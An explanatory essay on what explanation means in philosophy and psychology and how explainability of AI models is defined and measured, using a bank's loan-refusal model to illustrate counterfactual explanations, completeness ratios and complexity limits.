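# Explanation as a human notion, and how much of an AI system's behaviour can be explained

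## What an explanation is, and what is asked when someone asks why

An explanation, in the most common sense, is an answer to a question that begins with "why". Philosophers have argued since before Socrates about what makes such an answer good, and psychologists have studied for more than fifty years how people explain events and each other's behaviour in everyday life. Computer scientists took up the subject when they were building expert systems, which were programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. They returned to it in the 2010s, as systems that learn from data, and that even their makers find hard to follow, came into wide use. Their field, called explainable AI or XAI, takes the word "explanation" from ordinary conversation, where it has more than one meaning.

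Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan, and a loan officer reads her file and refuses. A second bank runs the same file through a statistical model trained on the records of past borrowers, and the model also outputs a refusal. She asks both banks, "Why was I refused?"

When a bank refuses an applicant and she asks why, she may want the cause, which is whatever in the officer's thinking or the model's arithmetic produced the refusal. Or she may want a justification, the reasons it was right to refuse her. *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, a 2025 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy by James Woodward and Lauren Ross, lists justification among the everyday uses of "explain" and adds that the standard philosophical theories were never meant to cover it. The cause and the justification can differ. An officer may refuse her because he dislikes her manner, even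 though her file contains sound grounds for refusal that played no part in his decision. She may also want whatever would make the refusal intelligible to her, which depends on what she already knows. An accountant needs a different answer from a school-leaver, and someone who suspects that the bank lost her payslips needs an answer that addresses the payslips.

A loan officer's reply usually seems to give the cause of a decision, justify it and make it understandable all at once. "Your income is too irregular" sounds like the cause, and it is a reason that any banker would accept and any applicant would understand, but nobody has checked whether it really was the cause. When a model decides, these three things are separate. The cause is a long calculation that the bank could print in full but the applicant could not use. The justification, if the bank has one, is the model's record with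 thousands of other borrowers. Someone still has to find an explanation the applicant would understand.

### Laws, interventions and contrasts

The modern philosophical debate starts with *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948), which treats an explanation as a deduction. In its opening example, a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, and the column dips briefly before climbing. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves the mercury more room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. The explanation combines particular facts about the glass tube, the mercury and the hot water (C₁ to Cₖ) with general laws about how the two materials expand and conduct heat (L₁ to Lᵣ). Together these logically imply the sentence E, which describes the dip and the rise.

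Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The description of the event must follow logically from the explaining statements, and those statements must include general laws that the deduction needs, be testable by observation or experiment, and be true. Hempel and Oppenheim also held that an explanation is not fully adequate unless the same argument, assembled beforehand, could have predicted the event. Many everyday explanations fail this test. For example, if someone puts a car accident down to a tyre that burst at high speed, the explanation is incomplete because nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone.

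By this standard the model is easier to explain than the officer. Its parameters and her file together entail the refusal, so it could have been predicted from them. (It is debatable whether a trained model counts as a "law", though it does cover every file the bank could feed into it.) Nobody has anything comparable for the officer. Hempel and Oppenheim discussed a 1946 collapse in cotton prices, which newspapers had traced to one nervous speculator, and conceded that nobody could yet state the laws of such behaviour precisely enough. The applicant would rank the two cases the other way, because she could use what the officer told her, whereas the model would give her only a long calculation.

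The best-known objection to the account concerns direction. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the flagpole's height, the angle of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines, and the deduction explains the length. But one can also deduce the height from the shadow by the same law, and hardly anyone thinks the shadow explains the height. Another counterexample, from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, concerns relevance. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he fails to get pregnant. The argument is sound and rests on a generalisation without exceptions, but it doesn't explain why Jones fails to get pregnant. The obvious diagnosis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that explaining an outcome requires citing its causes, which neither the deduction of the flagpole's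 height nor the argument about Jones does.

Woodward's own theory, which he set out in a book of 2003, builds causation in from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, one quantity causes another, on this theory, if some possible intervention on the first would change the second, or change its probability. An intervention is an experimental manipulation that can affect the outcome only by way of the supposed cause; a randomised experiment is the standard case. An explanation must then do more than entail what happened. It must answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", that is, show how the outcome would have changed had the starting conditions been others. Take the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. Its strength is

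λ / (2πε₀r),

where λ is the charge density, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a physical constant. Coulomb's law, from which physicists derive the formula, also gives the field that the wire would have if someone bent it into a loop. The colour of the wire has no place in the explanation, since repainting the wire would leave the field as it was. The pills drop out for the same reason: had Jones stopped taking them, he would still not have become pregnant.

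Causal generalisations of this kind hold over a limited range. Hooke's law gives the force with which a stretched spring pulls back, up to the point where the spring breaks. Woodward calls a generalisation invariant over the interventions for which it stays correct. An explanation without a stated range is hard to test.

This account suits the bank's model well because the bank can raise the income in the file, hold everything else fixed and rerun the model as often as it likes. The bank cannot test the officer this way because the officer would remember the first file.

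Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that it was a mistake to look for a single explanatory relation between a theory and a fact. Explanation, he wrote, is "a three-term relation between theory, fact, and context". Someone who asks why wants to know why one thing happened rather than any of a set of alternatives, and presupposes that some kind of information is relevant. Context determines both the alternatives and the relevant kind of information. In his example, someone who asks "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean this conductor rather than the one beside it, or now rather than last week. She may want to know what bent it or, if the shape does some job in a power station, what that job is. A good answer must be true, make the actual outcome more probable relative to the alternatives, and do better on these counts than rival answers.

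Van Fraassen answered the flagpole example with a story about a tower whose builder designed it to cast a shadow of a certain length, so that the shadow apparently explains the height. Philip Kitcher and Salmon were not persuaded. Critics reply that the builder's desire for such a shadow explains the height, and that this desire came before the tower, so causes still run in only one direction. Kitcher and Salmon also complained that van Fraassen had put no limit on what may count as relevant. On his theory, given a suitably defined relation of "astral influence", the position of the planets explains the hour of a person's death. He can answer that current science rules out astral influence, but then explanations are distinguished from non-explanations mostly by current science and only slightly by his theory.

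Theories of explanation disagree less about context than they seem to. They can all accept that context helps settle which question someone is asking. The dispute is over whether, once the question is fully specified, the audience's interests still affect whether an answer explains. Woodward accepts only the first role for context; according to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), he lets it do no more than fix the set of alternatives. That role already matters a great deal to a refused applicant, since a bank that mistakes her question can give her a true answer that is of no use to her.

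### How people explain things to each other

What explanations people ask for and give one another is an empirical question. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, because he thought that most researchers in explainable AI were relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He found that human explanations are contrastive, selective and social. Researchers in the field still take their working notion of explanation from this review, which later work cites in its 2019 journal version; *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) is a recent example.

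Miller uses "contrastive" in van Fraassen's sense, that people ask why P happened rather than Q, even when they don't mention Q. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the alternative was to leave it closed. It is a bad answer if the alternative was to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action. The loan applicant could be asking why the bank refused the loan rather than offering a smaller sum, why it approved a neighbour's loan but not this one, or why it refused this year after lending to the same applicant two years ago. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, don't think every why-question implies a contrast. They hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact, usually from curiosity, and then want the unbroken chain of causes that led to it.

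Explaining why P happened rather than Q is easier than explaining P alone. The philosopher Peter Lipton's rule is to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. An explanation of why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider" only needs to mention the animal's six legs, because spiders have eight. It can leave out wings, eyes and stingers, which a full account of the label would need.

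A selective answer leaves out most of the causes by design. It omits whatever the two cases being compared have in common, and whatever the listener already takes for granted. When asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, people cite the faulty seals and not the oxygen in the atmosphere, which was there at every launch. The remaining causes would still be too many to hold in mind. The psychologist Denis Hilton mapped the causes in a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash and counted over 20 events and 30 causes, all of them relevant, but people name only one or two.

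Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a story about a fatal crash to study how people choose among causes. A Mr Jones is driving home when a teenager on drugs hits his car with a truck and kills him. In one version Jones has taken an unusual route; in the other he has taken his normal route but left early. Participants imagined themselves as his relatives and completed a sentence that began "if only". They tended to undo whichever was unusual in the version they had read, the route or the early departure. When asked to identify with the teenager's family instead, participants more often undid something the teenager had done. Later studies found that people prefer to undo deliberate acts rather than accidents of circumstance, and inappropriate acts rather than proper ones. These studies used short written stories, and finishing an "if only" sentence is not quite the same as explaining, so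 the results are better evidence of which causes come to mind than of how, for example, a bank officer talks to a customer. Still, the effect of viewpoint matters, because two people can pick different causes from the same true list without either being wrong.

Undoing one cause at a time can also fail to identify any cause. Suppose the applicant's debts and her short work history were each enough for a refusal. If only one were corrected, the bank would still refuse, so neither passes a simple what-if test. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern handle such cases by giving each cause a degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before removing that cause would alter the outcome. Here N is 1 for both the debts and the work history, so each has a responsibility of one half. A bank officer who mentions only the debts is telling the truth, but the applicant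 may pay them off and be refused again.

Explanations are social in that the explainer fits them to what he thinks the listener believes. He also fits them to the kind of thing he is explaining. Bertram Malle's work, on which Miller draws heavily, shows that people explain intentional acts by giving reasons (the beliefs and desires in light of which someone acted) and explain everything else by giving causes. We might ask someone's reasons for choosing a book, but hardly her reasons for falling over. The officer's refusal calls for reasons, while the model's output seems to have only causes. Yet Maartje de Graaf and Malle argue that people will expect human kinds of explanation from machines too, because they ascribe human traits to them. Miller also reports that people are dissatisfied with a statistical generalisation as an explanation unless they are given a cause for the generalisation.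 This is awkward for statistical models, because an answer like "Applicants like you often default" leaves people asking why.

### Faithful and plausible accounts

The explainer and the listener may also want different things. Miller observes that if the aim is to win someone's trust or get her to act well, a less likely explanation that convinces her may work better than a more likely one that does not. An explanation is *faithful* when it matches what produced the output, and *plausible* when a listener finds it convincing. The printout of the model's calculation is faithful, but few applicants would find it convincing. The officer's sentence about irregular income is plausible, but it may not match what produced the output.

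Hempel and Oppenheim already distrusted the feeling of having understood. They borrowed an example from the sociologist Edgar Zilsel. If a town's morale collapses after long, heavy bombing, we can easily understand why, but we could understand just as easily if its people had become defiant. An account that fits both outcomes equally well gives no reason to expect either. Hempel and Oppenheim saw the same danger in explaining an action by motives conjectured afterwards. They accepted such explanations only if the supposed motives could be tested and if general laws connected such motives with such acts.

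Any account given after the decision is a *post-hoc explanation*. The term refers only to timing, so a post-hoc explanation may be faithful. Suppose the officer refused the applicant because he disliked her, but he cites her irregular income. If irregular income is a good ground for refusal, he has given a *rationalisation*, which offers good reasons that did not cause the decision. If he also believes what he says, it is a *confabulation* as well, a false account of one's own behaviour given sincerely. Neither implies the other, since a person can rationalise while knowing the real cause and can confabulate bad reasons.

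The *behaviour* of a system is what it outputs for each input over a stated range of inputs. For the bank's model, that might be its verdict on every file that a resident of the country could submit. "Irregular income" may be a faithful account of one refusal but a poor guide to the model's other verdicts, if the model accepts most freelancers and refuses many people on steady salaries. We therefore need a measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers. This coverage bears on what people call a system's explainability, a term without an agreed definition.

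The other question is whether people meet the standard they set for machines. The applicant thought the bank that used the model should give an explanation as good as the officer's one-sentence explanation, but nobody tested whether the officer's explanation was faithful to what went on in his head, or whether it would have predicted his decision on the next file.

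## Why explainability has no agreed definition

Philosophers have never agreed on what an explanation is, so computer scientists have no agreed account on which to base a definition of explainability. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) defines explainability as the potential of information to explain something, so which information qualifies depends on the theory of explanation. It lists five families of theory that came after Hempel and Oppenheim's. All except causal realism treat explaining as a pragmatic act, which depends on the people involved and their purposes.

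*“Explanation” is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) calls "explanation" a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word to which people attach different meanings. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car's software interpreted its inputs. The passenger wants to know that the car swerved to save a life, and a court wants to know which rules led to the damage and who is responsible for it. An explanation that satisfies one of them may not help the others.

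Over about the past decade, definitions of explainability have increasingly specified an audience and a purpose. This has not produced agreement, because nearly all of them use the word "understand" or a near synonym.

### Definitions that rest on understanding

Two early papers shaped the discussion. In 2016 Zachary Lipton called a model transparent if a person can comprehend its mechanism, and he separated three ways in which that might happen. A person might be able to work through the whole model, or grasp each of its parts, or grasp the algorithm that trained it. These come apart easily. In a decision tree with thousands of branches, any one branch is easy to read, but nobody can hold the whole tree in mind. (Lipton called the first of the three simulatability, a word that others now use for how well an explanation lets someone predict a system's outputs.)

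A year later Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim observed that researchers either inferred that someone must be able to interpret a system because it proved useful in practice, or used a class of model that everybody already assumed was interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted better evidence, and sorted it into three grades: experts doing a real task with the explanation, laypeople doing a simplified one, and numerical scores that involve no people. Their scheme identifies the kind of test a researcher has run, but not what the test measures.

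*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) lists 17 terms that researchers use more or less interchangeably, from "intelligibility" to "sensemaking". It also collects circular definitions, such as "something is explainable when we can interpret it". Another definition it records, from Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton, is that explainability is the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Miller adopted this definition in his review. It isn't circular, but it depends on what counts as understanding.

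Sokol and Flach's own definition of explainability is "insights that lead to understanding", by which they mean reasoning applied to transparent information about a system, given the listener's background knowledge. A small decision tree is both transparent and explainable to someone who knows how to read it. A very large tree is just as transparent, because every branch is visible, but most people can't reason about it unaided and need an algorithm to find the relevant branches. Background knowledge matters even for small trees, because laypeople tend to assume wrongly that the question at the top concerns the most important attribute.

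Sokol and Flach recognise that nobody can assess an explanation using their definition without first specifying what counts as understanding. They suggest testing understanding as teachers do, by questioning the listener, but the result depends on the questions. They use a light switch to illustrate two kinds of understanding. One person may know only that flipping the switch lights the bulb, while another knows that it closes a circuit and heats a filament. Both can operate the light and would pass a test on predicting when the bulb will light, but only the second could say much about another circuit. Whoever sets the test therefore chooses which kind of understanding counts, and the definition provides no basis for that choice.

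Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers and then debated the competing definitions with six philosophers and psychologists. Later authors build on the form of the resulting definition: a system S is explainable with respect to an aspect X, relative to an addressee A, in a context C, if and only if some entity E enables A to understand X in C by giving A a body of information I.

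In the bank example, S is the model, X might be its reasons for one refusal, A is the applicant and C is a letter that she reads at home. E could be a clerk or another program, since the explainer need not be the system itself. Calling a model "explainable" without specifying these terms is therefore as incomplete as calling someone "taller" without saying than whom. The model may be explainable to an auditor who has a week to study it but not to the applicant reading her letter. It may also be explainable in one aspect, such as which inputs it uses, but not in another, such as how it combines them.

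Much of the disagreement about whether a system is explainable goes away once people specify X, A and C, but "enables A to understand" is still undefined. The obvious test, asking A whether she understands, is unreliable. Gilpin and colleagues cite the psychologist Ellen Langer's 1978 finding that people are satisfied with empty information if it has the grammatical form of an explanation. Sokol and Flach mention a related tendency of people to believe they understand more than they do. An applicant may therefore say she understands when she has received only a plausible letter.

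### A criterion that someone can check

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, tried to turn this kind of definition into a test that a regulator could apply. They define an explanation of a model as a representation of it in some language, for some audience and purpose. A model is explainable if some representation of it is accurate, is in a language the audience understands, and achieves its purpose. This is close to the definition from Chazette and colleagues, with a requirement of accuracy added, but the procedure for checking it is new.

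Merry and colleagues first draw the model as a graph, with points for the inputs, the calculations and the output, and arrows for the numbers that pass between them. They can draw regressions, decision trees and neural networks in this way. The explainer then picks out a piece of the graph and attaches a hypothesis about what it does, together with evidence that the hypothesis is true. In one of their examples the piece computes

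f(age) = β₁(age − 50)² + β₀,

and the hypothesis is that it produces a U-shaped curve of risk with its lowest point at age 50. The evidence is the derivative, 2β₁(age − 50), which is zero at 50, and the second derivative, 2β₁, which is positive whenever β₁ is. Where the algebra becomes unmanageable they accept experiments instead, such as removing the piece and observing what changes. An experiment is weaker evidence, because the hypothesis might fail on inputs that nobody tried.

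The criterion also requires an explanation of how the pieces combine. If one piece computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure, someone has to establish whether the model adds or multiplies them. Each junction therefore needs its own hypothesis and evidence, and these combine, level by level, into one claim about the whole model. A model meets the criterion when the annotations cover every piece and every junction. Merry and colleagues offer this only as a sufficient condition, so a model that fails it may still be explainable.

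Merry and colleagues carried out the procedure on PREDICT, a statistical model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The model has 12 predictors and three terms for interactions between them. They wrote 12 annotations for the predictors, four for clinical groupings such as demographics, and one for the whole model. The claim in the annotation for age is that each further year raises the risk by about 7 to 8 per cent. The evidence is the model's coefficients, 0.0756 for women and 0.0676 for men, which correspond to multiplying the risk by 1.078 and 1.070.

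Setting claims beside evidence makes mistakes easy to find, and there is one in the case study. The annotation for smoking claims that ex-smokers have a risk 15 to 25 per cent above that of people who never smoked, but the figures given as evidence, 1.09 for women and 1.08 for men, correspond to an increase of 8 to 9 per cent. Merry and colleagues drafted the annotations with generative AI tools and then checked them by hand. I think the mistake counts partly in the method's favour, because any reader can catch it from the paper alone, which isn't true of mistakes in most explanations of models. It also shows that an annotation can still be false after a manual check.

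The paper's own example of a regression with 10,000 inputs suggests that the criterion still depends on "understand". Each input gets an annotation giving its coefficient, and one more annotation, for the junction, says that all 10,000 contributions add up. Merry and colleagues grant that this explanation is formally complete, but they call it vacuous and expect it to fail with most audiences because nobody would learn anything from it. At that point they call the model explainable in theory, but they later write that extremely large regressions are not inherently explainable. The graph gives no basis for choosing between the two verdicts, because it treats five inputs and 10,000 in the same way. To tell the cases apart, the criterion has to rely on a separate fact, that people can take in five things but not 10,000.

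Neural networks raise the same difficulty. Merry and colleagues consider a small network with 336 connections, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. It has 2³³⁶ possible subsets of connections, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹. They conclude that nobody could find the meaningful pieces, but a search need not try every subset. Someone could also annotate the entire network as a single piece and give its full formula as the hypothesis. Only the requirement that a hypothesis be "human-comprehensible" rules this out. The standard of evidence also depends on the audience, since a claim counts as verifiable if the audience accepts some method of checking it. For PREDICT the intended audience was academics who already work with predictive models, and the paper reports no test with doctors or patients.

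The criterion does separate whether an explanation is accurate from whether anyone understands it, two questions that earlier definitions conflated. Each claim about the model can be judged accurate or inaccurate on its own.

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, in *In Terms of Explainability* (August 2026), tried to build accuracy and understanding into the definition itself. They compared four earlier definitions of an explanation, which differ mainly in how much they demand. The strictest requires that the information make any representative of a target group understand the matter, and the mildest requires only that it contribute to understanding. Leue and colleagues chose the mildest wording, reasoning that people usually reach understanding over several exchanges. They then added the requirements that the information be "provably correct" and that its contribution to understanding be measurable.

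Requiring explanations to be correct rules out false but illuminating stories, which Chazette and colleagues' wording allows unless understanding something already requires true beliefs about it. But the requirement is very strict. The loan officer could not prove his sentence about irregular income, and Leue and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of a system's surroundings can be completely correct. They also concede that an explanation need not be correct to count as one, and include the requirement because explanations built on false information are undesirable. Their definition is therefore a useful standard for good explanations, but it doesn't settle what counts as an explanation.

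A simpler problem with the demand for measurement is that the paper supplies no measure. Leue and colleagues admit that there is no uniform definition of understanding. Instead, they stipulate that a person understands something if and only if she has one or more "understanding-related abilities", ranging from recognising content to designing it. This definition is circular, though abilities can at least be tested. It also does not specify which abilities the applicant needs or how well she must exercise them.

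### Exact definitions of narrower things

Some kinds of explanation do have exact definitions. One is the *counterfactual explanation*, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed for automated decisions. It is the smallest change to the input that flips the output. If the model f gives the output f(x) for the input x, the explanation is the input x′ that

minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x),

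where d measures how far apart two inputs are.

Suppose a bank's model gives one point for every £1,000 of income, subtracts two for every £1,000 of debt, and approves a loan at 20 points. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £8,000 has 30 − 16 = 14 points, so the model rejects her application. She would reach 20 by earning £6,000 more or by owing £3,000 less. The change to her debt is smaller in pounds, but the change to her income is smaller as a percentage, at 20 per cent compared with 37.5 per cent. Both answers describe the model exactly, so which one counts as "the" explanation depends on the distance measure, d, that someone chooses.

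A counterfactual explanation also doesn't show whether the applicant can make the change. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) notes that such an explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model and still useless, for instance if it requires a change of age or race. It also reveals little about other applicants, who may be at a different distance from the threshold.

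An *abductive explanation*, by contrast, is the smallest set of inputs that fixes the output, so that if those inputs keep their present values, the output stays the same whatever values the other inputs take. (Some researchers require only that no input in the set be superfluous, which allows several explanations of different sizes.) Suppose a second bank refuses anyone who has missed a payment, and also anyone who is both new in her job and heavily in debt. One applicant meets all three conditions. The smallest set is the missed payment alone, because it guarantees a refusal. Yet clearing it would not get her the loan, since her new job and her debt together are also enough for a refusal. The smallest counterfactual change would clear the missed payment and also alter either her time in the job or her debt.

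An abductive explanation doesn't show how the model uses the inputs. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) distinguishes explanations that identify the attributes behind a decision from those that show how the attributes entered into it. Sheh and Monteath complain that researchers often stop at the first kind, though the paper's examples mostly date from the 2010s. An abductive explanation also depends on the range of inputs over which the output must stay fixed, and checking it can be laborious. With 40 yes-or-no inputs left free, there are about a trillion combinations to check, unless the model's structure allows a shortcut. For a model that classifies photographs, the smallest set of inputs that fixes the output could be scattered pixels that mean nothing to anyone.

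Both definitions can be exact because neither mentions a listener. They define an object that one can compute from the model. Chazette and colleagues were trying to answer the question of whether that object helps the applicant, and the bank faces the same question as soon as it puts the object in a letter.

### How researchers manage without a definition

Moshkovitz and colleagues tried to find out how much the lack of definitions matters in practice. In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, they use two surveys to argue that the field has produced methods before deciding what they are for.

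For the first, they collected 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences. They date the papers to 2023 and 2024, but the detailed results also include one conference from 2025. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each paper and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about its claims. According to the model's answers, 77 per cent of the papers mainly proposed a new method, 11 per cent contained a formal definition of explainability or interpretability, 11 per cent included a study with human users, and 56 per cent claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful.

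The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the exact figures. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked the language model by answering 25 randomly chosen items themselves, barely more than one per question, and agreed with it on 22 (88 per cent). The 12 per cent disagreement rate is about as large as the share of papers with a definition, so the true share could be noticeably lower or higher. The question also covered only *mathematical* definitions, which would exclude wordings like Chazette and colleagues'. The sample leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. A smaller check on 2025 papers from a computer vision conference and a language-processing one found even fewer formal definitions (0 and 3.6 per cent) but nearly twice the share of user studies.

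The second survey asked 34 people who had used post-hoc explanation methods about a recent project. They named 40 distinct methods in total. About half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and fewer than a third because rigorous research supported it. When asked about difficulties, 15 people (44.1 per cent) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Five had not checked at all but assumed their explanations were correct because the results matched their expectations, which amounts to accepting an explanation because it is plausible.

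The survey had only 34 respondents, about 70 per cent of whom worked in universities, so the results are weak evidence about banks or hospitals. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. They also excluded another nine respondents who used only models interpretable by design, which was reasonable because most of the questions concerned post-hoc methods.

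The best evidence against worrying about definitions comes from the same survey, in which 26 of the 34 reported that the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Many useful concepts have no formal definition. Doctors treat pain without one, and people compared temperatures with thermometers long before physicists could define temperature. If explanations help people find faults in models, perhaps the term does not need an agreed definition.

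Moshkovitz and colleagues consider three objections of this kind. The first is that the field may be too young for foundations, and would do better to discard bad methods and try new ones. The second is that quick empirical work may help practitioners sooner than theory would. The third is that agreement may emerge from the methods themselves, as it did in deep learning, where working systems came well before any theory of why they worked. They reply to the first that foundations can be clear goals for future methods rather than theorems about current ones. They answer the second by predicting, more than arguing, that short-term tinkering wastes effort in the long run.

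Their answer to the third objection is much better. Deep learning could do without theory because everyone could see whether a system's predictions had improved, and explainability has no comparable signal. The same answer applies to the thermometer, whose early users had no definition of temperature but could agree that one bath was hotter than another. Explainability researchers often can't agree about particular cases. Sheh and Monteath report that some consider neural networks unexplainable while others think explaining them is quite possible, and attribute much of the dispute to the two sides expecting different kinds of explanation. The title of one 2019 paper says that attention, a record of which words a language model weights most heavily, "is not explanation", and the title of a reply says that it "is not not explanation". The 26 satisfied practitioners don't settle the matter either,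 because many others in the survey had no way to tell a good explanation from a bad one, and earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misread.

The field lacks an agreed way of telling when an explanation has succeeded, more than it lacks a definition of the word. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for something close to this. Without insisting on mathematics, they want researchers to state what they are explaining and to whom, and then test whether the explanation improves a person's performance at a particular task. A bank could test its letters by checking whether applicants who had read one predicted the model's next decision better than applicants who had not. Two researchers could measure success at that task and get the same answer, though people mean more than this by understanding. Other researchers leave the listener out, and score a simpler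 account of a model by how complex it is and how often it is wrong.

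## How the share of behaviour explained can be defined, and what has been proved about its limits

A simpler account of a model is itself a kind of model, so anyone can score it without asking a listener to judge it. They give both the same inputs and count how often the outputs agree. For example, a bank's model might approve a loan if the applicant has a high income and either no past default or a guarantor. Someone might explain this model with the rule "applicants with high incomes are approved". The three yes-or-no facts have eight possible combinations, and the explanation is wrong about one of them, an applicant with a high income, a past default and no guarantor.

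| Income | Past default | Guarantor | Model | Explanation | Share of applicants at a second bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | No | Approve | Approve | 10% |
| High | No | Yes | Approve | Approve | 10% |
| High | Yes | Yes | Approve | Approve | 10% |
| High | Yes | No | Refuse | Approve | 30% |
| Low (four files) | Either | Either | Refuse | Refuse | 40% |

The explanation agrees with the model on seven of eight files, or 87.5 per cent. But the rule "always refuse", which uses no information about the applicant, agrees on five. The explanation makes one error instead of three, so it closes two thirds of the gap between that rule and full agreement.

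That calculation counts every file equally. Suppose a second bank uses the same model, but its applicants are distributed as in the last column, with the one exception making up 30 per cent of them. The explanation is now right about 70 per cent of applicants. "Always refuse" is also right about 70 per cent, made up of the 40 per cent with low incomes and the 30 per cent in the exceptional group. The explanation is therefore no more accurate than "always refuse" at this bank, although neither the model nor the explanation has changed. If the exception made up 44 per cent of applicants and each other file 8 per cent, the explanation would be wrong about 44 per cent and "always refuse" about only 24 per cent. A figure for the share explained therefore means little without the range of inputs and how common each one is.

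### The completeness ratio

Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan gave this kind of score a general form in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022). They wanted to know how much of the predictable part of people's behaviour an economic theory captures. Their ratio is

completeness = (E_base − E_expl) / (E_base − E_best),

where E_base is the average error of a baseline, E_expl is the average error of the explanation, and E_best is the lowest average error that any prediction from the same inputs could reach. A completeness of 0 means that the explanation does no better than the baseline, and 1 means that nobody could do better with those inputs. For the loan model with equal weights the three errors are 3/8, 1/8 and 0, which gives two thirds again.

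The formula includes E_best because some behaviour is noisy. Suppose a loan officer replaces the model and follows the same rule, but gives the opposite verdict at random one time in ten. Nobody who has only the file can predict his verdicts more than 90 per cent of the time. Over the eight files, "high income is approved" is now right 80 per cent of the time and "always refuse" 60 per cent. The explanation therefore closes half of the 40-point gap between "always refuse" and perfect prediction, or two thirds of the 30-point gap between "always refuse" and the achievable 90 per cent. The second figure is the sensible one, because the officer follows the model's rule and the explanation captures as much of it as before.

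What counts as noise depends on what is in the file. If the officer reverses his verdict whenever an applicant's manner annoys him, those reversals look random to anyone who reads only the file, and an explanation could reach a completeness of 1 while leaving out a real cause. The bank's model takes only the file as input. Unless it samples its outputs at random, it always gives the same answer for the same file, so E_best is zero.

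The share explained also depends on which baseline is chosen. If the baseline were a coin toss, which is wrong half the time, the explanation of the loan model would close three quarters of the gap instead of two thirds.

A high score also does not show that an explanation is faithful. If all the bank's high earners lived in three postcodes and nobody else lived there, "Applicants from those postcodes are approved" would score exactly as well as the rule about income, even if the model had never received a postcode. To tell the two rules apart, someone would have to change the income in a file, but not the address, and rerun the model.

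*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects the formulas that machine-learning researchers use to score explanations and sorts nearly all of them under four properties. *Fidelity* is another name for faithfulness. *Complexity* is the effort a user needs to understand an explanation, though in practice the formulas measure some kind of size. *Robustness* concerns how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and *homogeneity* is whether a property such as fidelity is the same for different groups of people. An average can hide a difference between groups, as at the second bank, where the explanation is right about everyone without a past default but only half of those with one.

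Some explanations, such as a list of the inputs that mattered most, make no predictions that can be scored. Subhash and colleagues describe the common workaround of keeping the listed inputs, resetting all the others to reference values and running the model again. Suppose the list for a high-earning loan applicant contains only "income". If the reference values include no past default, the model still approves her and the list looks adequate. If they include a past default and no guarantor, the model refuses her and the list looks wrong.

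### The best explanation of a given size

A completeness ratio scores an existing explanation, but it doesn't show how good an explanation of that size could be. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) approaches this question through *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity of a function g, written K(g), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g. A table of a million verdicts that alternate between "approve" and "refuse" has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. If someone chose each verdict by tossing a coin, almost certainly no program much shorter than the table could print it. Switching programming languages changes the complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters little for large functions.

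Rao treats both a model f and its explanation g as functions from inputs to outputs. The quantity of interest is

ε_f(k) = the lowest error E(f, g) that any g with K(g) ≤ k can reach.

A related quantity, κ_f(δ), is the smallest complexity an explanation needs to keep its error within δ. The error can be either an average over the inputs that occur in practice or the worst case, meaning the largest disagreement on any single input.

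For something as tiny as the loan rule the fixed number of bits swamps everything else, so it is better to count the facts that an explanation may mention. These are the lowest errors possible:

| Facts mentioned | Average error, equal weights | Average error, second bank | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 30% | 1 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 30% | 1 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 10% | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

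The worst-case column can't separate useful explanations from useless ones, because each verdict is either right or wrong and a single mistaken file gives an error of 1. The average columns can, and they also show that returns don't always diminish steadily as an explanation gets longer. At the second bank, the first fact gives no improvement, the second gives 20 points ("high income and no past default" is the best rule, or one of the two best) and the third gives 10. Rao proves a theorem about diminishing returns for smooth functions, but it holds only beyond some unspecified complexity. That could be the complexity of the model itself, where the error is already zero.

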